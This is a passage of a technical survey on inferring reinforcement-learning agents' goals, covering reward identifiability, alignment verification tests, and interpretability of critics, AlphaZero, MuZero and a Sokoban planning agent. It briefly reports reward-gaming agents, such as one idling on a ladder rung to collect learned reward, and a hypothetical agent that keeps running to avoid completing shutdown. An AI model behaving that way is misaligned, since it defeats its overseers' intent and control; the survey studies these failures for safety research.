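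We can't tell from these probabilities whether the agent is seeking the prize or avoiding the charge. Every Q-value in the bottom row of the table above is 9 times the one above it, minus 10. Subtracting 10 has no effect on a softmax, and a temperature τ of 0.9 instead of 0.1 cancels the factor of 9. An agent that is charged per step and has τ = 0.9 therefore also goes right 87% and 71% of the time. We would need to know τ to rule out this agent. The probabilities also measure differences in value only if the policy has reached the optimum. Those of a PPO policy needn't measure them.

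Even with τ known, one number per state is missing. Substituting the Bellman equation into the soft-optimal relation gives

$$R(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we can put any function in place of V and get exactly one reward function for which the policy is soft-optimal. They also explain this by counting. The corridor has four rewards to find, and the policy supplies one independent probability per cell, so two numbers remain free. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) reports the same limit for a type of policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. Such a policy can rank the actions within a state but can't measure how good the state is.

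If we have both the soft-optimal policy and its value function, the equation determines the reward completely. This is a reason to keep an SAC agent's critic after training.

If the value function isn't available, a second policy can help recover the reward. Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different dynamics, usually determine that reward up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best in the never-ending tasks they consider, but it can in the corridor with a door, where a large enough penalty per step makes leaving early the best plan. Each policy must also be optimal for its own setting, so in practice one would have to train a second agent, which might not have the same goal as the first.

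### Rewards that agree until something changes

The missing number per state is the potential Φ from the previous section. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping with such a potential always preserves the optimal policy. They also showed that no other change, apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number, is guaranteed to preserve it without more knowledge of the environment.

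The prize and the per-step charge are related in this way. If we multiply the prize by 9 and use a potential of 10 in both cells and 0 at the goal, every step in the original corridor has a reward of −1. The new door distinguishes the two rewards because the per-step reward for leaving through it is −1, while a properly shaped reward would be −10. The agent gives up a potential of 10 when it leaves.

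Changing the controls can also distinguish two rewards. The previous section's shaped reward pays 0.45 for pressing right in cell 1, 0 for pressing left in cell 1, −0.5 for pressing left in cell 2 and 0.5 for entering the goal. An inspector who has only the policy might settle on this reward, and it would predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. If the controls in cell 1 are then swapped, pressing right bumps the wall and pressing left leads to cell 2. Under the original reward, the best plan is now to press left and then right, for a return of 0.9. Under the shaped reward, pressing right in cell 1 forever is worth 4.5 and going to the goal is worth 0.45, so the inspector would predict that the agent never leaves cell 1.

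Shaping as Ng and colleagues define it would still work after the swap, because the bonus depends on which cell the agent reaches. In the inspector's version, the bonus has become a fixed reward for pressing a button. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that rewards indistinguishable under one set of transition probabilities can lead to different policies under another.

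Q-values also don't fully determine the reward when it depends on which state an action leads to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Q-function then fixes only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Say an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases gives the same Q-values as −100 for A and 102 for B. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to A, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives −100. The paper shows that once an action's dynamics change, the reward recovered for that action could have any average. This doesn't happen if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as in the corridor.

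A soft-optimal policy leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as its Q-function, and it also leaves reward shaping undetermined. If we know only that a policy is optimal, the reward could differ by any change that keeps the same actions best in each state, which is a far larger set. We can compute the policy from the Q-function, so we can't learn anything about the reward from the policy that we couldn't learn from the Q-function.

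Uncertainty about the reward matters only when predicting what the agent would do in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of data identify the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment.

### Testing for alignment without recovering the goal

An inspector may only need to know whether the agent will do what a person wants, not the agent's exact reward function. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) design a test for this. They call an agent exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, and ε-aligned if its return under that function is at most ε below the best achievable from every state.

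The exact tests assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function. They also assume that this function and the one it is tested against are weighted sums of the same known features. For each state, the tester compares the best action under the second function with each worse one, feature by feature, and checks that the agent's weights always favour the best action.

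The corridor needs two features, reaching the goal (with weight p) and taking a step (with weight c). From cell 1, going right instead of left gains 0.09 discounted prizes and avoids 0.81 discounted steps, so an aligned agent needs 0.09p − 0.81c > 0. From cell 2, the condition is 0.19p − 1.71c > 0. Both reduce to p > 9c. The prize-seeker (p = 1, c = 0) passes, and so does the agent penalized for each step (p = 0, c = −1). An agent rewarded for each step as well as for the prize (p = 1, c = 0.2) fails. If the corridor has the door and the human wants the prize, the test also requires p + c > 0, and the agent penalized for each step fails too. Passing the test therefore shows alignment only in the environment the test was built for.

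How many questions the tester must ask depends on what the agent can answer. Here k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to:

| What the tester can ask for | Queries needed for an exact test |
|---|---|
| The reward weights | 1 |
| The reward in chosen states | At most k |
| V and Q | At most k(d + 1) |
| Preferences between pairs of trajectories | A number that grows only logarithmically with the precision needed |
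| Sampled actions | No finite number is enough |

The test based on V and Q uses the subtraction from the start of this section, so it is just as sensitive to errors. Actions alone can't prove that a policy is good, because a bad policy may get lucky. A corridor agent that flips a coin gives the right answer 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. Someone who can read the policy's probabilities, as a developer can, may instead check that every action with a positive probability is a good one. But they must check every state, while a few well-chosen queries are enough for values if the assumptions hold.

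Brown and colleagues also tried shortcuts that use only actions. In random grid mazes, the most accurate shortcut was to ask for the agent's actions along a few especially informative trajectories, and it was nearly perfect. In a driving simulator, they built tests from preferences between trajectories. When a program played the human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of these needed only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

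They also prove that a tester who can build environments can check ε-alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function by using just two. In each, the agent can stay in its current state or gamble between the states the human ranks best and worst. Suppose the human rates a state at 0.6 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the margin for error is 0.05. The agent should stay when the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best state and should gamble when the chance is 65%. If it chooses correctly for every state, its rewards must be close to the human's.

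So a policy can reveal nearly everything about a goal if we choose the situations and the agent responds rationally in each. A trained network may not respond rationally. If it has never seen a gamble of this kind, its answer would tell us more about how it generalizes than about its goal. The test also assumes that the human has one true reward function to compare against. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) drops that assumption and examines whether a learned model meets requirements drawn from a distribution.

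### Mistaking value for reward

Using the values themselves as the reward, without the subtraction, fails in the corridor. If we rewarded an agent at each step with V for the cell it stands in, walking back and forth between the cells would be worth about 9.5 from cell 2. Entering the goal would end the rewards, so the agent would never finish.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that mixing even a little value into the reward can cause misalignment. Its example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1 and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. Each time the agent tries to leave the common state, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state. The human wants the highest average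 reward per step, so the agent should keep moving through the three states.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. The instrumental goal has a high value, almost 17 more than the common state, because the prize is one step away. Now let the agent maximize a proxy reward that is (1 − β) parts true reward and β parts value:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

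Once β exceeds about 0.13, the best plan under the proxy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst any policy can do. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a β of about 0.002 is enough to cause this. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some high-value, low-reward state is easy to stay in.

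Such mixtures can easily arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. The usual method is to show people pairs of short clips and assume they prefer the one with more total reward. But people also care about the state a clip ends in. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people count the value of that final state, and each clip shows a single step, then with unlimited data the method learns V plus a constant instead of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

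Their real example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent has to use a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained by other researchers on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward for being on the ladder was high and the agent could keep collecting it. Their hypothetical example is an agent whose designers want it to shut down. If its reward function rewards steps towards shutting down, the agent may keep running so that it can keep taking them.

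Mistaking the advantage for reward is safer in theory. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people's preferences reflect how each action compares with the best one available. The advantage Q − V equals R + γV(s′) − V(s) on average, which is the true reward shaped with V as the potential, so the optimal policy stays the same. In the corridor, stepping right has an advantage of 0, and stepping left has −0.09 in cell 1 and −0.19 in cell 2. But a small error can change the optimal policy. If the learned advantage for stepping left in cell 1 were 0.1 too high, bumping into the wall would give a reward of 0.01 each time, and the agent would do it forever. That may be part of why agents trained on approximate advantages did badly in the paper's experiments.

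### When a value leaves out the direction

So far we have treated values as numbers that an inspector can look up for any state and action. A neural network may instead compute a value from a compressed summary of the situation, and a summary that is good enough to predict the value can be useless for predicting the action.

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*. An agent on a number line must step left or right to reach a goal. The value depends only on the distance to the goal, so a network can predict it perfectly from that distance. But a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right are the same distance away, so an agent given only the distance can't tell which way to go.

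They measure the loss with conditional mutual information, which is how much one thing tells you about another when you already know some third thing. A summary Z of the goal G is action-sufficient if, once we know the state S and the summary, the full goal adds nothing about the best action A:

$$I(A; G \mid S, Z) = 0$$

Value sufficiency is the same condition with the value in place of the action, and it provably doesn't imply action sufficiency. In a small grid world with two cubes to move, where both quantities can be calculated exactly, success followed action sufficiency much more closely than value sufficiency across many different summaries. A summary that kept only directions worked well even though it lost the distances needed to predict value, while one that kept only the value did badly.

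The effect also shows up in simulated robot tasks. Hyeon and colleagues tested agents in which one policy sets subgoals and another carries them out. Replacing summaries learned by predicting value with summaries learned by predicting actions raised the success rate from 1% to 28% on a task with four cubes, and from 5% to 53% on a cube task with camera images. Bad value estimates don't seem to explain the difference, since in a related test the values rose steadily along the best route to the goal.

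*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its distance from every state and shows that this is always enough to choose optimal actions. This result and the seemingly opposite one above are both right. A single value from the current state isn't enough to recover the direction, however accurate it is, because from position 0 the goals at −1 and +1 are equally far away. But from position 1 their distances are 2 and 0, so an agent or inspector who knows which action leads to which neighbouring state can recover the direction by comparing those states' values.

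## How to inspect a value network and a world model

A value network computes each value from features it has detected in the agent's observation, such as the outline of an enemy or a gap in the floor. An inspector who can find those features can ask which raised a value and which lowered it. The inspector can ask the same about a policy's outputs, but a value network is easier to study because it has a single output on a known scale.

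CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits, and its only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin at the end. If we count the bonus as 1, the critic's output is the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take. The policy has nine outputs, one for each button combination, and three of those combinations do nothing. A drop in value always means worse prospects, but when the probability of jumping goes up, an inspector still has to work out why.

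Even so, the value combines the chance of reaching the coin with the time it takes to get there. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a value of 0.9 could mean a 10% risk of dying just before the coin, or certain success about 105 steps away.

### Tracing a value back to objects on the screen

Attribution calculates how much each feature contributed to an output. Researchers applied it to a PPO agent that had played CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The agent used one network, which took in a single small image and output both a value and a policy. The researchers split this network at the third of its five convolutional (image-processing) layers. The first part, A, turns an image x into feature activations, and the second part, F, turns those activations into a value, so V(x) = F(A(x)).

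The simplest attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, which is how fast the value changes as that activation changes. But the gradient at one point can be misleading. Suppose F = c(1 − b), where c is how strongly the network detects a coin and b is how strongly it detects a buzzsaw. With c = 1 and b = 0.5, the value is 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 for the coin and −1 for the buzzsaw, so the attributions are +0.5 and −0.5. They add up to 0, so they don't account for the value of 0.5.

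The team instead used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while turning all the activations up together from zero:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, the average gradients are 0.75 and −0.5, so the coin gets +0.75 and the buzzsaw gets −0.25. These add up to 0.5, as they should, because the attributions sum to V(x) − F(0), the value minus the network's output when every feature in that layer is zero.

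For a real frame, there is an attribution for each of 32 channels at every position on the screen. The team compressed these into a few recurring patterns, then found the pieces of real game screens that activated each pattern most. Some patterns clearly matched coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the network's value estimate, and hazards usually lowered it.

The sign isn't always so sensible. The team's best guess is that this happens because objects tend to appear together, as coins and long walls do at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its predictions would be about the same, but in the second case an inspector might conclude that the agent dislikes walls. Attribution also can't show whether the coin matters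 as the source of reward or only because it indicates that the level is ending. Checking that requires levels in which the coin is missing or somewhere else.

### Finding mistakes and testing them with edits

A critic also helps an inspector decide which moments to look at. The CoinRun team searched for steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the critic had predicted. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. The team called these errors hallucinations, which were too brief to affect what the agent did.

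The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the team could usually see why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent had no memory, so while in mid-air it drifted towards the buzzsaw and couldn't turn back in time.

To check their reading of the features, the team edited the network by hand. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of activations, and they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored that direction. In symbols, they multiplied the weights by

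$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of an activation that lies along v and keeps the rest. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted what killed the agent:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
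| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits were strikingly specific. The extra deaths from enemies moving right probably happened because enemies can turn round. But the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels when the team made them invisible.

The edits changed behaviour because the actor and critic shared the layer. Features found through the value function can therefore also affect the policy, but an inspector can't assume this when the networks are separate. The team edited only hazard features, not the coin feature.

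### Why saliency maps need the same kind of test

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers make one by measuring gradients, blurring small regions or masking objects, and often use the highlighted parts to explain the agent's behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps, drawn from 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims explained what the agent had learned, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

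They then tested some explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known story, trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. The saliency map of their agent highlighted the area around the tunnel. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, or moved the bricks, ball and paddle to the other side, the tunnel no longer stood out in the same way. This counts against the idea that the agent recognizes tunnels in general. The test measured saliency rather than aim, so the agent may still sometimes aim at a tunnel.

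In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomized it or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, so it was using the score. But the score stayed about as salient as before, and changes in its saliency had little relation to changes in reward. The saliency map correctly marked the score as important but didn't show how the agent used it. They also tested a third explanation, that enemies become more salient as they get closer, but found almost no relation between distance and saliency.

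These agents were actor-critics, and nothing suggests the problem is confined to policies. An attribution from a critic is also only a hypothesis about what the network has learned until someone tests it by changing the feature or the game.

Comparisons between kinds of agent need care when some have learned much less than others. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) reports that DQN's saliency maps were more diffuse than those of several other agents in CoinRun. This is weak evidence that value-based agents are harder to inspect, because the DQN agent's rewards stayed low throughout training and its maps may have been diffuse only because it had learned very little.

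### Critics that memorize the level

The CoinRun team could find readable features only after training on many different game levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and a few fixed rules. Consistent with the hypothesis, the readable features were mostly about objects.

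They tested this by training two agents on each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense. Averaged over agents and judges, the results were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

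The trend is large, but the judgments were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features readable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess how many levels an agent had seen. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The agents trained on few levels had features that responded to irrelevant background objects, and their predicted value rose smoothly as the level went on. They seemed to have memorized how many steps were left. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) found the same pattern in the values for Ninja, another platform game. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost in a straight line through a level, while one trained on 10,000 levels didn't. This supports the link between training on few levels and memorization, but they didn't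 judge whether the features were readable.

They also explain why a critic would memorize. Two Ninja levels open with the same arrangement of objects, and in both the agent should move right. One has a black background and takes a trained agent 24 steps, while the other has a blue background and takes 50. Reaching the goal earns 10, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the two opening values are

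$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

Without using the background, a critic's best prediction is about 9.64 for both, which is wrong by about 0.13 each time. It can remove that error by learning that black means a short level and blue means a long one. Learning this would not improve the policy, since the right move is the same. An inspector who noticed that black backgrounds raise the value might think the agent was seeking them out, when the critic was only using them to estimate the distance to the goal.

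When the actor and critic share a network, the memorized details can harm the policy too. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels, and those trained on more levels had less accurate critics but did better on new levels. They got better results by giving the critic its own network and training the actor's network to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage depends much less on the level's length because it only compares actions within a state. They also made two other changes to the setup, but the main idea is to let the critic memorize while keeping what it memorizes out of the actor.

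### What separate actors and critics keep

Garcin and colleagues used mutual information to measure how actor and critic networks differ, comparing PPO agents that have separate networks with PPO agents that have a single shared one. They ran the comparison on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels that includes Ninja and a version of CoinRun.

| What the network's features carry information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
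|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The first row measures memorization. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse an agent can do across all levels than on its training levels, and the limit shrinks to zero if the actor's features carry no information about the level. The third row measures how well the features capture the effects of the agent's own actions, and the last measures how well they capture how one moment leads to the next. Inspecting a separate critic is therefore useful for learning what the agent expects to happen, but of little use for learning how it is responding.

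They illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act well, but it mainly needs to know how many parts are left to predict its return. If it had to act on the critic's features alone, it couldn't tell good parts from defective ones, and its best option would be to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

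The +37% for the actor is odd, since nothing trains a separate actor to predict value. The critic's estimates seem to steer the policy toward situations where the return is easier to predict. The actor's observations then contained more information about value, but its features didn't keep a noticeably larger fraction of it. A critic can therefore shape an agent's experience during training even if it shares no weights with the actor and the developer later deletes it.

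### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Attribution traces a value back to features, whereas a probe tests whether the network's activations contain a concept that people already understand. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero's search uses the network's value estimates, so they affect which moves it chooses.

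Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written formula for judging positions. The formula has separate scores for things like king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). For each concept, the researchers took up to 100,000 positions from human games and trained a probe to predict the concept's score from one layer of the network:

$$\hat c = w \cdot z + b$$

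Here z is the layer's activations, and w and b are the probe's weights. They kept the probe simple by adding a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, so that it couldn't compute chess concepts itself. They also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers for comparison.

Each probe was scored by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Other probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which means the network does some looking ahead before the search begins.

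The probe's worst errors included 12 cases where it rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will play out the exchange.

McGrath and colleagues then turned to the value output itself, and tried to predict it from a few concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the 32,000-step version had learned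 what pieces were worth, and that the 64,000-step version was better mainly at judging king safety.

This may be the best case so far of people reading a value function in familiar terms, but the weights they read describe only means, the things that usually go with winning. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game. Someone who had the weights and didn't know this could easily conclude that its goal is to collect pieces, yet Kramnik saw the 64,000-step version sacrifice material for an attack.

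Probes have the same weakness as saliency maps. A probe may detect something that only accompanies the concept, and it can't show that the network uses what it finds. Editing the activations would be a better test, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this could push the network into states it never normally enters. It is also hard to change only one chess concept. For instance, removing a queen that shields its king from attack also puts the king in check.

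Human concepts may also miss things AlphaZero knows that people don't. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts in AlphaZero's activations without human labels. The researchers kept concepts that they could teach to another AI agent and that looked different from those in human games. They then made puzzles from these concepts to test whether four top grandmasters could learn them. The search covered only concepts that correspond to simple directions in the activations, and it used one concept to explain each plan.

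### What MuZero's model leaves out

AlphaZero searches with the real rules of chess, so every step of a plan it searches is a position a person could set up on a board. MuZero's learned model turns the current observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change those numbers. MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves, so the predicted next state has no training target of its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

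The theory behind this approach is called value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions 𝒱 if it gives the same one-step update as the real environment for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model},\,\pi}[r + \gamma v(s')] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real},\,\pi}[r + \gamma v(s')]$$

A model can satisfy this and still be wrong about what happens. In the corridor, stepping right from cell 1 gives no reward and leads to cell 2, which is worth 1 under the best policy, so the update is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A model that predicts reaching the goal at once, for a reward of 0.9, gives the same update although it omits cell 2. But for the agent that flips a coin, cell 2 is worth only 0.79, so the real update is 0.71, while the model still gives 0.9.

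Adding more policies and value functions to the sets rules out more wrong models, until only the true one is left. MuZero's training would catch this error, because it checks each reward, but it wouldn't catch a wrong state that led to the right rewards, values and moves. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects a simplified version of MuZero's training loss to this theory, which might suggest that MuZero learns a value-equivalent model in practice.

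*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that MuZero's learned model only partly matches its environment. The researchers trained MuZero on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on Breakout. They gave the learned model sequences of actions and compared the rewards it predicted with the rewards those actions earned. For MuZero's own behaviour, the predictions were nearly perfect over a few steps but got worse over longer stretches. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. Models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in the two control tasks.

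They also tested how this affects planning. They removed the value network, so that the search had to rely on the model's predicted rewards, and made the search try all actions equally instead of following the policy's recommendations. Planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. These results and the failure that Hamrick and colleagues saw even with a perfect simulator suggest that MuZero's model and value function are both reliable mainly near the agent's usual behaviour.

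The policy normally hides this problem. Suppose a MuZero agent in the corridor has almost always stepped right, and its model wrongly predicts a reward of 2 for stepping left from cell 2. A search that follows the policy will hardly ever try that step, so the agent walks to the goal as usual. But if the search tries every action, it will find the imaginary reward and the agent will turn back.

This makes MuZero's plans much harder to read. An inspector can list the actions the search favoured, along with the predicted rewards and values, but the latent states in between needn't correspond to anything the agent would see. He et al. cite earlier work showing that these states can drift well away from those that real play produces. Running the planned actions in a simulator would show where they lead, but if the model was wrong, the agent chose them for a different outcome. The model's errors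 are also largest for unusual plans, which are probably the ones a safety inspector most wants to read.

Other model-based agents may be easier to inspect. Dreamer's model learns to reconstruct the agent's observations, so a developer can view its predictions as images. He et al. suspect that this kind of training also helps a model generalize when data is scarce, but they tested only MuZero, in three deterministic environments.

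## How to inspect a policy network

A policy network outputs only the probability of each action, and in the corridor those probabilities could be the same for two different goals. If the agent represents a goal, it does so in the network's hidden layers. An inspector has to find that representation and then show that it affects the agent's actions, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

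### Probing and intervening

Most researchers first guess a concept that the agent might use, such as whether the exit is to the left or the right, and train a probe to predict it from the network's activations. They compare the probe with controls, then alter the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

When a concept has several possible answers, a linear probe uses a separate list of weights $w_k$ to score each answer k, and picks the one with the highest score. The same weights can be used to edit the network, by adding them to the activations g with some strength α:

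$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g, \qquad g' = g + \alpha\, w_k$$

Suppose g = (2, 0.5), the weights for "left" are (1, −1) and the weights for "right" are (−1, 1). The scores are 1.5 for left and −1.5 for right, so the probe predicts "left". Adding α = 2 times the weights for "right" changes the activations to (0, 2.5) and the scores to −2.5 for left and 2.5 for right. If the agent now turns right, the network was using those activations to choose its direction. If it still turns left, the network may not use them, or it may have a second copy of the information that the edit missed.

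As in the AlphaZero study, the probe can be compared with the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation or on a network with random weights. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls interventions an important check on whether a representation affects the output. An intervention needs its own control, such as a random edit of the same size, since any large disturbance might change what the agent does. Even a good probe may not give a usable edit. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that earlier researchers struggled to alter features they had found with linear probes.

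### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent with no world model or built-in search. Its network has a memory and three layers, all of which it updates three times before each move. Each round of updates is called a tick. Every layer has 32 activations for each square of the 8×8 board.

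The behavior of such agents had already provided some evidence of planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the agent learns to give itself extra computation, often by pausing for a few steps before it acts. But the pauses don't show what the network is computing.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan with two concepts, which apply to each square separately. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so a probe that predicts them must be picking up information about the future.

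The probes predicted both concepts far better than probes that saw only the board. To make a prediction about a square, they used only that square's 32 activations, and adding the activations for its neighbours barely helped. A researcher can therefore draw the predictions as arrows on the board to see the plan. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

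The routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often several grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which builds a route from both ends until the two parts meet. In some levels the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, its plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

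To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route:

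| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits did surprisingly well, and their success varied a lot between random probes. The box result in layer 1 is therefore fairly weak evidence that the agent uses the plan, but the results in layer 3 are hard to explain otherwise. The probes also began to work at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

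### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler way to read the plan in a network of the same design. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and could label 75 of them. Many were path channels, in which a high activation on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction.

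They tested the labels by editing channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| Channels edited | Number | How often the edit worked |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Future box movements | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future agent movements | 10 | 53.2% |

Edits based on probes worked 82.5% of the time for box movements and only 20.7% for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. (Their own score for agent movements is low partly because those channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box, and they didn't leave those moments out.)

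They also worked out how the network builds a plan by reading the weights that connect the channels. Suppose a box must move right along a row, from square 1 to a target on square 8. The finished plan is a high activation in a "right" channel on squares 1 to 7. The network starts by activating squares 1 and 7. The weights then spread each activation to the next square along, so after one update the plan covers squares 1, 2, 6 and 7, and after three it is complete. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight.

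When a route runs into a wall, the network puts a negative activation there. The same weights spread it back along the route and erase the last few steps, which lets another route grow. When researchers forced the activation at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

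This is an unusually complete account of a trained agent, and it led to a repair. The network had trained on 10×10 boards and failed on much larger ones because its plans faded as they got longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15×15 to 25×25.

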